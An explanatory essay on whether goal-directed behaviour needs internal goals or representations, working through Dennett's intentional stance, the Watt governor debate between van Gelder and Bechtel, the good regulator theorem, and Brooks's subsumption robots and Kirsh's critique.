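# Whether goal-directed behaviour requires internal goals and representations

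## What is being asked, and the main answers

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that reaches the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbance. For example, a mouse that raids a pantry every night will come in along a pipe if someone blocks the gap under the door, and will climb if someone moves the oats to a higher shelf. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about what a system must have inside it to behave like this. The same dispute arises over bacteria, simple machines and computer programs that carry out tasks on their own.

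The mouse's behaviour can be described in two ways. In the first, the mouse wants the food and knows where it is. Internal states represent the pantry and specify the food as the outcome, and together they select the mouse's movements. In the second, the mouse's body, habits and surroundings together produce the visits. Hunger makes it restless after dark, it keeps close to walls, the wall leads to the door, the smell of oats grows stronger along the way, and earlier successes have made the route a habit. Each step sets up the next, so the mouse does not need an internal map of the kitchen. Both descriptions predict the same visit on an ordinary night.

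The Transmitter's essay *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, and treats it as the defining feature of animal behaviour. This definition could apply to an animal with or without internal goals, because a mouse can "pursue" food simply by getting to it reliably. The term "goal-directed behaviour" also leaves open what produces the behaviour.

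*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early attempt to define purposeful behaviour neutrally, but it already contained the disagreement. It deliberately left internal structure aside and called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, while a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way but towards no final condition. The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that its remaining distance from the goal controls the correction. Yet the paper also holds that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. When a person lifts a glass of water, they select the outcome and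 the muscle contractions follow. The paper therefore treats purpose both as something an observer may attribute to the torpedo's movements and as something in the body of the person lifting the glass.

### Representations and internal goals

Writers often confuse the claim that intelligence needs representations of the world with the claim that it needs an internal goal. A representation is an internal state that stands for something else, that the system uses in that role, and that can be wrong. An internal goal is a state inside a system that specifies an outcome, helps to select actions, and can change while the rest of the system stays the same. For example, turning the dial of a room thermostat from 18 to 21 degrees makes the device work towards a different temperature without changing anything else in it.

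An animal can represent its surroundings without having an internal goal, and it can have an internal goal without representing its surroundings. A mouse might store the layout of the kitchen and use it to move quickly in the dark, but run the same circuit every night and eat whatever it meets. This mouse represents its surroundings but has no internal goal. Another mouse might have an internal setting for oats that makes it wander at random until it tastes them, where a different setting would make it wander until it tasted cheese. This mouse has an internal goal but no record of where anything is. One could object that the setting for oats represents an outcome that does not exist yet, and that goals are therefore a special kind of representation. Even so, the claims about surroundings and goals need different evidence. Brain activity that tracks the mouse's position would support the claim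 that it represents its surroundings, but not the claim that it has an internal goal.

### Why correlation is not enough

The word "representation" has looser and stricter uses. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information about something, the information is useful for the system's tasks, it is in a format that other parts of the system could use, and those parts actually use it. In much of machine learning, a state needs only the first property to count as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues do not rank the looser uses below the stricter ones, since each suits a different kind of research. However, the strict sense is the relevant one for explaining what produces behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also uses a strict sense, in which a representation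 must carry information, be used, and be able to misrepresent.

Correlation alone is not enough to make one thing represent another. A person's heart rate rises with excitement, and green leaves are a sign of past sunlight. If correlation were enough, every effect would represent its cause and every cause its effect. Correlation also cannot account for misrepresentation, as Baker and colleagues show with the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image. At first the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system seems to have misrepresented the object's position, but its states depend on the scene as closely as before, so a measure of correlation would not detect the error.

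Their other example is seeing a face in an electrical socket. Suppose an area of the brain responds in the same way to faces and to such sockets. If its activity represents whatever it correlates with, it represents "face or face-like object" and is right every time. The response to the socket counts as a mistake only if we also assume that the activity serves some task, such as finding other people. Error therefore depends on what a state is for, which is one reason the debate about representations keeps raising questions about goals.

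Showing that a system uses information is harder than showing that the information is present. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain must process them much further to do so. A state may also hold relevant information in a convenient format without affecting what the animal does. Researchers often train a simple program to read information out of recorded brain or network activity. If the program succeeds, the information is available in that activity, but the system may or may not use it. *Representation Biases* describes case studies in which neuroscientists' methods of analysis did not give the expected results when applied to computational systems whose workings were already understood.

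The philosopher William Ramsey's "job-description challenge" requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain what the state does that makes it one. He argues that states which merely covary with something fail the challenge, as *Predictive processing and the representation wars* recounts. A defender of representations can answer that a state is a representation partly because of how it is used. According to *Situated Neural Representations*, a neural state has content because it can track a target, predict how the target will develop, and guide behaviour with respect to it.

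Scientists are less sure what counts as representation than their vocabulary suggests. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) presented 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers with invented experiments in which part of the brain responded to faces or other stimuli. The participants rated six ways of describing the response, including "representing", "carrying information" and "responding". They were uncertain about which brain activity involves representation and preferred causal descriptions. A published statement that some brain area "represents" food may therefore mean little more than that the area responds to it.

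### Realism, instrumentalism and the intentional stance

Realism about goals is the view that having a goal is a fact about the system that doesn't depend on who describes it. Instrumentalism is the view that "it has goal G" is a useful description, not a report of a separate inner fact. A realist who says that a mouse wants oats can be wrong about the mouse, just as a doctor can be wrong about an infection. For an instrumentalist, the statement is justified if it helps people predict the mouse's behaviour.

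The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, took a position between the two. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its needs, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. The mouse has been in the pantry, so it should believe that there are oats there, and it needs to eat, so it should want them. One can then predict, without knowing anything about its brain, that it will look for another way in when the gap under the door closes.

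The obvious worry is that this view makes everything an agent. Dennett considers a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

A harder objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick, concerns Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They do not need the intentional stance, so it may seem that people have beliefs and desires only for observers of limited intelligence. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss an objective fact, which is that a stockbroker who orders 500 shares could have used countless different movements of finger and voice with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how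 well it works is a matter of fact.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this idea more exact. A picture of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot, whatever it shows. If the dots form regular bars, a sender can instead transmit the rule ("ten black, ten white, and so on") and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so ten stray dots add roughly a hundred bits to the rule. As noise increases, the saving shrinks and eventually disappears. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found it. "The mouse is after the oats" is a short description of many paw movements over many nights, with some exceptions, so by Dennett's standard it picks out a real pattern.

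It does not show that anything in the mouse's brain has the same shape. Dennett distinguishes two empirical claims. The first is that the intentional stance describes a real pattern in behaviour, and the second is that a matching pattern inside the head produces it. He regards the first as beyond serious doubt and the second as plausible but unproven. He takes the second seriously mainly because small increases in what a system must handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a brain of finite size presumably relies on some compact and extendable scheme of representation. Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of a "language of thought" in the brain, held that beliefs would not be real without the inner pattern. Dennett answers that many small processes can also produce order in behaviour together, even if none of them has that order itself.

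Dennett accepts an uncomfortable consequence of his position: two observers might describe the same person's beliefs and desires differently, disagree about particular predictions, each dismiss their failures as noise, and do equally well in the long run. He holds that both patterns would then be real and that no deeper fact would decide between them. A thoroughgoing realist about goals has to reject this. According to Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Dennett at first called his view instrumentalism and later regarded the choice of word as "a tactical error". The view is hard to label because Dennett agrees with realists that a goal is a fact regardless of who describes it, and with instrumentalists that the fact need not be a separate item inside the system.

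### Three theories of what is inside

Representationalism, the dominant view in psychology and neuroscience, explains intelligent behaviour by internal representations and the operations a system performs on them. Its best cases are abilities that deal with absent things, such as a mouse's ability to plan a route it has never taken, because nothing the mouse can currently sense could guide the behaviour.

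Enactivism is a family of views on which cognition is a self-maintaining organism's activity in its surroundings, rather than the processing of internal representations. Many enactivists accept that organisms have purposes, but think these purposes come from their need to stay alive, not from a stored description of an outcome.

According to the free energy principle, any system that persists apart from its surroundings can be described as minimising a bound on how improbable its sensory states are. Supporters of the principle disagree about whether the probability model in that description is a representation inside the system or a tool used by the scientist describing it.

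### Four questions for any particular system

These positions are easier to assess against a particular system than in general, and four questions bring out where they differ.

1. Which outcome recurs despite disturbance? An observer can answer this from outside, by blocking routes and moving the food. If the mouse keeps returning to an empty pantry while the oats stand open in the hall, the recurring outcome was a place and not a food.

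2. Does an inner state stand for the surroundings, and does the system use it that way? The most telling evidence comes from altering the state. If activity in the mouse's brain stands for oats on the left-hand shelf, then producing that activity artificially should send the mouse to the left when the oats are on the right.

3. Does an inner state specify the outcome, and can an experimenter change it and leave the rest alone? A mouse with such a state could come to avoid oats and still know its way around the kitchen. If the only way to alter where it ends up is to retrain the whole route, the outcome belongs to the habit, and the mouse has no separate goal.

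4. What does a description without such states fail to predict? Taken literally, the answer might always be "nothing", since Dennett's Martians can predict everything from physics. The question is more useful when it concerns what a description leaves ununified, or cannot extend to new circumstances. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, contrasts a thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many ways which no single mechanical explanation brings together. For the pantry mouse, the revealing night is the one when every familiar route is closed. An account in terms of walls, smells and habits then has to say in advance what the mouse will do, and an account in terms of a wanted food and a known location predicts that it will try an unfamiliar way to the same shelf.

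## The steam-engine governor and whether its arm angle represents speed

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a nearly steady speed. It is a much simpler case than the mouse, because all its parts are visible and a few equations describe how they move. Philosophers who agree about the parts and the equations still disagree about whether the governor represents anything.

A steam engine drives machinery through a heavy flywheel, which slows down when the machinery becomes harder to turn and speeds up when the boiler pressure rises. An attendant could correct these changes by hand with the throttle valve, which controls the flow of steam. In the late eighteenth century James Watt automated this correction by adapting a mechanism from windmills. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Centrifugal Governor* page, windmills had used the mechanism since the seventeenth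 century to regulate the distance and pressure between millstones.

Gears connect the flywheel to a vertical spindle, so their speeds are proportional. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball (a "flyball") at its end. When the flywheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. Less steam then reaches the engine, which slows down. When the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine picks up speed.

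### The speed depends on the load

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard model of the governor, based on work dating back to Maxwell (1868). Its variables are the angle ψ between the arms and the spindle, and the angular speed ω of the flywheel. The engine's turning force, or torque, is k cos ψ. It is greatest when the arms hang straight down and the valve is fully open, and it falls as the arms rise. The flywheel speeds up when this torque exceeds the load and slows when it is less than the load. The arms rise when the effect of the spin exceeds that of gravity, and friction damps their swing.

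The whole system is steady when two conditions hold:

cos ψ₀ = G/k

n²ω₀² = g/(l cos ψ₀)

Here ψ₀ and ω₀ are the steady values of the arm angle and the flywheel speed. G is the load's torque against the engine, and k is a constant relating the height of the balls to the engine's torque. The gear ratio n is the number of turns the spindle makes for each turn of the flywheel, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and l is the length of the arms. The first condition means that the engine's torque equals the load's. The second means that the balls are turning at the only speed that holds them at the angle ψ₀.

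Suppose the arms are 0.3 metres long and the gear ratio is 1. If the load is half of k, cos ψ₀ is 0.5 and the arms stand at 60 degrees. The speed is the square root of 9.81 / (0.3 × 0.5), which is about 8.1 radians per second, or 77 turns a minute. If the load rises to 0.6 of k, the arms settle at about 53 degrees and the speed at about 7.4 radians per second, or 70 turns a minute.

Engineers call this loss of speed "droop". A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay wider open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the spindle turns more slowly. The governor therefore meets the definition of goal-directed behaviour only in part. It brings the engine back to the same speed after a brief disturbance, but after a lasting change of load the engine settles at a different speed.

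No part of the device stores a target speed. The speed of 8.1 results from the combination of the load, the gearing, the arms and gravity, and the load is not part of the governor. The length of the arms comes closest to an internal goal, since shortening them to 0.25 metres would bring the more heavily loaded engine back to 8.1. But the same arms would hold the engine at 8.9 under the lighter load, so their length does not specify a speed the way a thermostat's dial specifies a temperature. Describing the governor as an agent that wants to keep the flywheel at 8.1 also makes predictions worse. Such an agent would hold 8.1 under the heavier load too, but the correct speed, given by the equations, is 7.4.

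### Van Gelder's argument

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science with his 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* He argued against the view that thinking consists of computations on internal representations. He wanted to show that a task that seems to require computation can be solved in another way, and he suggested that minds may be more like the governor than like a digital computer.

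He began by imagining how a programmer would solve Watt's problem. A computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and the valve adjustment that would produce it, make the adjustment, and start again. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, Wheeler (1993), who defended an earlier version of the argument, lists the parts this would take, including a speed sensor, a pressure gauge, devices for the calculations and an executive to put the steps in order. The parts would pass representations of speed and pressure to one another. This machine would also have an internal goal, because someone could overwrite the desired speed without changing anything else.

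Watt's governor does the same job without measuring, calculating and acting in sequence. Its arms move the valve while the flywheel is still changing speed. One could object that the imaginary computational governor is needlessly elaborate, and that a simpler one would look more like Watt's. Wheeler answers that even a simpler one would have to measure, compute and act in separate stages to count as computational.

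Van Gelder called the intuition that the arm angle represents the engine's speed attractive but misleading. His main reason was that the angle and the speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". The flywheel's speed affects how the arms move, and the arm angle affects how that speed changes. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time, the governor and the engine are coupled. Wheeler explains that each system's changing state sets a quantity in the other's equations. Van Gelder concluded that standing for something is too simple a relation to describe this coupling, and that representation is "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply".

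He also denied that the angle reliably tracks the speed. If the engine is running steadily at 7.4 radians per second and someone disconnects a machine, the load falls from 0.6 to 0.5 of k. The arms are still at 53 degrees, so the valve lets in more steam than the engine now needs and the flywheel accelerates. The arms lag behind the speed as they rise, so their angle does not match the current speed until the system settles at 8.1 radians per second. Wheeler points out that these unsettled periods matter most, because they are when the engine needs governing.

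### Bechtel's reply

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), argues that the arm angle represents speed. On his account, a representation involves something represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on that state to act. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the arm angle and the valve.

Bechtel's main evidence is the reason the governor has arms. The flywheel's speed can't directly open or shut a valve, so Watt had to convert it into something a mechanical linkage could use, the height of a pair of arms. The flywheel, arms and valve work on different physical principles, and Bechtel argues that they work together because the arm angle stands in for the speed. Van Gelder had observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel replies that the device is so simple that nobody needs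 to spell this out, and that anyone explaining the governor to a puzzled listener would start by pointing out how the arms register speed.

On Bechtel's view, the delay does not prevent the arms from representing speed. Baker and colleagues' case of the prism glasses showed that a theory of representation has to allow for error. Bechtel's does, because it depends on what a state is for rather than on how closely it tracks its object. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms, because there has never been a leak. The detector still represents leaks when it sounds. Similarly, the governor's arms briefly misrepresent the speed when they lag behind it.

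Bechtel also denies that mutual influence rules out representation. A state can stand for something and also help to change it. For example, a navigator's estimate of a ship's position affects where the ship goes. This seems right, and it removes van Gelder's main reason for rejecting representation, but it does not establish that the governor has any representations. For that, Bechtel relies on the claim that the valve uses the angle *as* standing for speed, and it is open to question in what sense a valve can do this.

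### Is the arm angle more than a link in a chain?

The first section suggested testing a supposed representation by altering it, and the governor seems to pass this test. If someone lifts the governor's arms by hand while the engine is running slowly, the valve closes and the engine slows down further, as if it had been running too fast.

But a gun's firing pin also passes this test. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, reports that William Ramsey, whose "job-description challenge" the first section described, uses the pin as a counterexample. The pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, it causes the gun to fire, and the designer put it there for that purpose. Pushing it by hand also fires the gun. Yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. So if altering an inner state changes behaviour in the expected way, the state is a working part of the mechanism, but it could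 still be only a link in a causal chain rather than a representation.

Bechtel could answer that the arm angle has more structure than a firing pin. Every steady angle above zero corresponds to one speed, and larger angles correspond to higher speeds. Ramsey accepts some inner states as representations because their structure matches that of something else, but only if the system uses them as a substitute for that thing when it solves a problem, as a rat might use an inner map of a maze. The governor doesn't use its arms this way. If the spindle came loose from the flywheel, the arms would drop and the valve would open fully, and nothing in the device could work out how fast the engine was going.

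Tonneau thinks that van Gelder and Bechtel probably disagree because they mean different things by "representation". The evidence supports this, since neither disputes how the governor works. Bechtel counts a state as a representation if it carries information to a part whose function is to use it. Van Gelder accepts a similar definition in words, but he has in mind items that a program stores and manipulates. Bechtel suggests that van Gelder may really be objecting to these more sophisticated representations, and he allows that psychologists may sometimes assume them unnecessarily. Tonneau also quotes Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), who concluded more harshly that a science needs a stricter definition of its central concept if it is unclear whether the concept applies to such a simple machine.

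If one accepts Bechtel's account of function, the arm angle meets two of the three conditions in this report's definition of a representation, because it stands for the speed and can be wrong. Whether it meets the remaining condition depends on how much "used as standing for it" requires. The governor has a representation if it is enough that a part responds to the angle and has the job of doing so, but the firing pin is then hard to exclude. It has none if the system must be able to use the state when what it stands for is out of reach. This stricter reading is more useful for the cases that follow because it distinguishes a mouse planning a route from a valve on a linkage.

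One can still ask what the word "representation" adds to the equations. Bechtel's three-part description is much less detailed than the equations and predicts nothing that they don't. A defender can reply that the two descriptions are compatible, because the equations specify the relation that Bechtel describes. According to the equations for the governor with 0.3-metre arms, a steady angle of 60 degrees corresponds to a speed of 8.1 radians per second, and 53 degrees to 7.4. At any steady speed below about 5.7, the arms hang straight down, so the angle gives no way to tell those speeds apart. The defender's reply is fair, but it means that "representation" is a name for part of what the equations already describe.

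### From the governor to the mind

Even if van Gelder is right that the governor has no representations, the governor may tell us little about thinking. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, agrees with him about the governor but rejects the inference from the governor to minds.

Van Gelder wanted the governor to play the role in his theory that the Turing machine plays in the computational theory. A Turing machine is an abstract mathematical device that defines a class of computers, and one can prove that a given system is equivalent to others in the class. The governor is a single physical object, and calling the mind "relevantly similar" to it leaves open which similarities count. Eliasmith concludes that the governor can only serve as an example and that its lessons were already familiar from research on neural networks. Those lessons are that different kinds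 of system can do the same task and that a cognitive task need not involve manipulating symbols.

Eliasmith also finds a tension in van Gelder's position. Van Gelder recognised that a theory of mind without any representation would probably fail, as behaviourism had. He therefore allowed dynamical systems to have representations of a new kind, such as the states a system tends to settle into or the paths it takes through its possible states. Eliasmith asks why a term that covers so much does not also cover the governor. Van Gelder does not seem to have a good answer, because denying that the governor has representations requires a narrower notion of representation than the one he applies to the mind.

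Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, likewise thinks that the debate has relied too heavily on intuitions about very simple devices. He proposes that enactivists instead compare the mind to an analog computer, such as the MONIAC, a machine that models a national economy with flowing water. Like the governor, the MONIAC works by continuous physical processes, but it also computes, so it is a counterexample to the idea that continuous mechanisms cannot be computational.

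Van Gelder's argument still supports the narrower claim that a system can correct a disturbance without storing a target or calculating what to do, as the governor does. But the governor is always physically connected to the engine it responds to and has only one kind of correction to make, so it does not show that a system could find food by an unfamiliar route in the same way.

### Does every good regulator need a model?

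A well-known theorem seems to contradict even this narrower claim. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If they were right, one might argue, the governor must contain a model of the engine, whatever philosophers conclude about whether its arm angle represents speed.

The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it concerns optimal regulators, meaning those that minimise the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that the simplest of these optimal regulators must each be a "homomorphic image" of the system it regulates, a simplified copy that may treat several different states as one.

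Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a certain load by opening the valve halfway and sometimes by opening it fully. If the two responses lead to different speeds, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always using the one that leads to the more common speed, so it was not optimal. If they lead to the same speed, a regulator that always used one of them would be simpler and work just as well. In either case, the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state of the system. In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions. The model need not be a separate internal state that the regulator uses, or be capable of error.

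A valve that has jammed shut shows how weak the theorem's standard is. It keeps the engine at zero speed under every load, so the outcome is perfectly predictable, and the valve's response could not be simpler. By that standard, the jammed valve is a good regulator and a model of the engine. The theorem also has no bearing on internal goals, because entropy measures how consistent an outcome is, not whether anyone wants it.

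Watt's governor is not optimal in this sense. With it, the engine settles at 8.1 radians per second under one load and 7.4 under another, although a different controller could hold the same speed under both. The theorem therefore does not apply to the governor. The theorem's original version also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, whereas the governor responds only to the speed of its spindle and not directly to the load or the boiler pressure.

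Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, replace this assumption with a more realistic one. Their agents sense only part of their surroundings, and their actions can depend on past events. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, the result is that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates in response to what it senses. The new theorem covers many more systems than the old one, and its "model" is more than a fixed list of responses.

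The drawback is that the model is now part of the observer's interpretation. If the governor counts as performing a regulation task, an observer can treat the arm angle as a belief about the engine and the movement of the arms as a change in that belief. The 2025 theorem guarantees that some such interpretation exists, but not that it is informative or that anything inside the device corresponds to it. Dennett also required the intentional stance to improve our predictions, and for the governor it does not. An instrumentalist can easily accept the theorem, but a realist who thinks that some regulators really have beliefs or goals needs evidence about how those regulators work inside, because the theorem applies equally to regulators that have neither.

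## Brooks's robots, built without stored goals or a central model

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out whether a machine without a stored plan could do much more than the governor. His robots had to work in ordinary offices, where people walk about and move furniture. He made the case for them in "Intelligence without representation", written in 1987 and published in 1991.

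Earlier mobile robots worked much like van Gelder's imaginary computational governor. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path through the model and then moved. Brooks (1991) writes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that such robots were extremely slow, largely because perception and model-building took so much computing. Stanford's Cart lost track of its position when the sun moved and the shadows shifted. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective on Brooks's article, recounts that Brooks gave up specially prepared test environments along with explicit representations.

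### Avoid, wander, explore

Brooks built his control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors and producing its own behaviour. He called this design the subsumption architecture. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how it worked in his first robot, Allen, which sensed its surroundings by sonar.

The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If a person stood one metre in front of Allen and a wall was two metres behind it, the wall's push would be a quarter as strong as the person's. The layer added up the opposing pushes, so Allen would back away from the person. A separate reflex stopped Allen if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it.

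The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it picked a random heading and added the pushes from nearby obstacles to it. If the heading was due left, with a strength of 1, and the person was still in front, Allen would move left and somewhat backwards.

The wander layer sent its commands by tapping into a wire that already carried the avoidance layer's commands. When a message arrived on the tap, it replaced the avoidance layer's message for two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. The wander layer therefore had to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stopped, the avoidance layer's commands got through again. The avoidance layer kept computing its pushes, and the stopping reflex worked as before. Brooks could add a new layer without changing the ones he had already tested.

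The third layer used the sonar to pick out a distant place and replaced the random heading with one towards it. Avoiding obstacles still took Allen off course, so this layer monitored the distance and direction the robot had travelled and sent corrections.

Tom and Jerry were two toy cars controlled by such layers. One layer drove a car towards moving objects and another stopped it before it hit them. Together they made the car follow its target at a short distance, which neither layer did alone. The whole three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, and no part of it compared the car's distance from the target with a desired distance. The gap depended on how close an object had to be to trigger the front sensor, much as the governor's speed depends on the length of its arms.

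### Herbert collects a can

Herbert, a later robot, wandered around offices, took empty soda cans from people's desks and brought them back to where it had started. Jon Connell programmed it so that it could store nothing for longer than three seconds and the modules that produced its behaviour could not send one another messages. Each module had its own connection to the sensors, and a network with fixed priorities determined which module's commands reached the motors.

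The modules coordinated through the robot's body and surroundings instead. A laser scanner found a shape like a can, and the module connected to it drove Herbert until the arm faced the can. This module sent nothing to the arm. The arm's own modules monitored the wheels and started moving the arm once the wheels had stopped. When sensors on the arm located the can, the arm lowered the hand until there was a finger on each side of the can. An infrared beam ran between the fingers, and the hand closed on anything that broke the beam. The closed hand caused the arm to pull back.

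Herbert got home by following rules such as turning left after going through a door southbound, using a compass for direction. It had one set of rules for the way out and another for the way back, and chose between them based on the gap between its fingers. Brooks reports tens of trials in which Herbert reliably found cans, more than 100 pick-ups and many hours of navigation, but only one demonstration of the entire task, at the end.

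Herbert had no map and planned no paths, though an observer would probably say that it wanted a can, planned a route and remembered the way back. Brooks chose the robot partly to show how misleading such a description is. The description also affects what one would predict. If someone held out a can, Herbert took it and pulled back its arm, which fits the idea that it wanted cans. But the hand would presumably have closed just as readily on a stapler, and Herbert would have carried that home too. If someone had moved it to an unfamiliar corridor with a can in its hand, it would have kept applying the same turning rules and probably ended up in the wrong place.

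Nothing in Herbert meets the definition of an internal goal, because the outcome was built into its routine. Connell would have had to change how it recognised and grasped objects to make it collect cups, and rewrite its turning rules to give it a new home. The gap between its fingers could more plausibly count as a representation. Bechtel could say that it stood for "carrying a can", because the navigation rules relied on it and it would have been wrong about the stapler. On the stricter reading that ruled out the governor's arms, the gap was just a link in a causal chain, because it was useful only while the fingers were touching the object.

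### How much Brooks rejected

"Intelligence without representation" draws a conclusion and a hypothesis from the robots, labelled (C) and (H). (C) is that in very simple intelligence "explicit representations and models of the world simply get in the way", and it is better to use the world as its own model. (H) is that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". Herbert is good evidence for (C), because it had no stored picture of a desk to update when someone tidied it. (H) is a much stronger claim, and a can-collecting robot gives it little support.

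Brooks requires a "Creature", his term for a complete robot of this kind, to maintain "multiple goals" and to change which ones it pursues as circumstances change. Yet he denies that it needs explicit representations of goals for some process to choose between. These claims are compatible if the required goals are the purposes of the robot's layers. Allen, for example, had the purposes of staying clear of people and reaching distant places. Its designer could list these purposes without the robot containing such a list, and what was nearby determined which one governed its movements.

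This answer works for Herbert but only partly for Allen, Brooks's first robot. Allen's third layer selected a place and kept correcting the robot's course until it arrived. The selected place could change while everything else stayed the same, so it was a modest internal goal, which is more than Brooks's slogans suggest the robot had.

This reading fits Brooks's later clarification that he had not advocated doing without representation entirely. He rejected the central, symbolic representations of traditional artificial intelligence (AI), which a general reasoning program could manipulate. He also rejected explicit representations of goals. But he allowed partial, task-specific models of the world, and said that systems like his can make predictions, form plans and have goals.

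His example is Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić programmed to map an office. Whenever Toto detected a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a free piece of its control network became the node for that landmark and linked to the nodes for neighbouring places. Pressing a button activated the node for a destination. The activation spread along the links, and when it reached the node for Toto's current position, it indicated the direction of the shortest path. If Toto got lost, it could find its place on the map again.

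Toto had a representation even in the strict sense. Its nodes stood for places, the robot used them to head for places it could not currently sense, and they could misrepresent where it was. It also had an internal goal, because pressing a different button changed the destination without changing the map. It had no central program that read the map, since the nodes found the route themselves. Brooks's considered position is therefore about how to organise representations and goals, and it allows a robot to have both.

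### Tasks that the senses cannot settle

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991), a reply published in the same journal volume as Brooks's article, examines the suggestion that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh defines a concept as something a creature can combine with other concepts to form new thoughts, so anyone who has the concept "red" can think of red apples and red paint. He argues about concepts because "representation" is too loose a term. Brooks's robots contain many wires whose signals vary with things in the world, and if that were enough to count as representation, Brooks would be using representations himself.

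Kirsh concedes that behaviour can be complicated and still need no concepts, provided that the surroundings contain enough cues and mistakes are easy to undo. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the player can tell from the shapes on the table whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. The player therefore has to look carefully but doesn't have to plan ahead.

Many ordinary activities do not meet these conditions. Kirsh lists activities that involve predicting other people, preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses, following advice or a recipe, solving problems such as how much paper will wrap a parcel, and creating something new, as in much of language. Making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring might need only Brooks's kind of control, but someone first has to work out how many cups to put out for guests who may not have arrived, and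 how to stack the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour.

Kirsh's argument about desires bears most directly on goals. A robot of Brooks's kind would choose food by what Kirsh calls the refrigerator model. It opens the door, and what it takes depends on what is inside and how strong its current needs are. But a person might turn down a dull breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch. Nothing in the refrigerator corresponds to the lunch, and the choice depends on taste, comfort and diet as well as hunger. Kirsh argues that an agent can weigh such options only if it represents them separately enough to compare them.

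Brooks compares this kind of objection to denying that an elephant has any intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess, and he points out that researchers in traditional AI also solved small problems first. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he admits that nobody could yet tell whether his approach would scale up, and adds that the same was true of traditional AI. These are reasons to continue the research, but they don't show that a robot built his way could make tea. Toto is a better reply because it could travel to a place out of sight, but it used a map to do so.

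Clark and Toribio, in *Doing without representing?*, put the objection in the form philosophers still discuss. They argued that some problems are "representation-hungry", either because the thing that matters is absent, nonexistent or merely possible, and so cannot affect the senses, or because it is abstract. For example, the valuable objects in a room may include a coin, a letter and a violin, which share no look or smell that a detector could respond to. Successes like Herbert's do not bear on such problems, because a can on a desk is a concrete object that the robot can sense.

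Opponents of representation reply that a thing's absence doesn't show that something inside must stand in for it. A person planning a trip relies on calendars, timetables, other people's reminders and practised routines, so the planning may be a series of skilled responses to things that are present. This reply is somewhat persuasive where such aids exist, but less so for an animal that takes a new route to food it can't sense. Its supporters also still have to explain how the person reads the calendar as being about next week.

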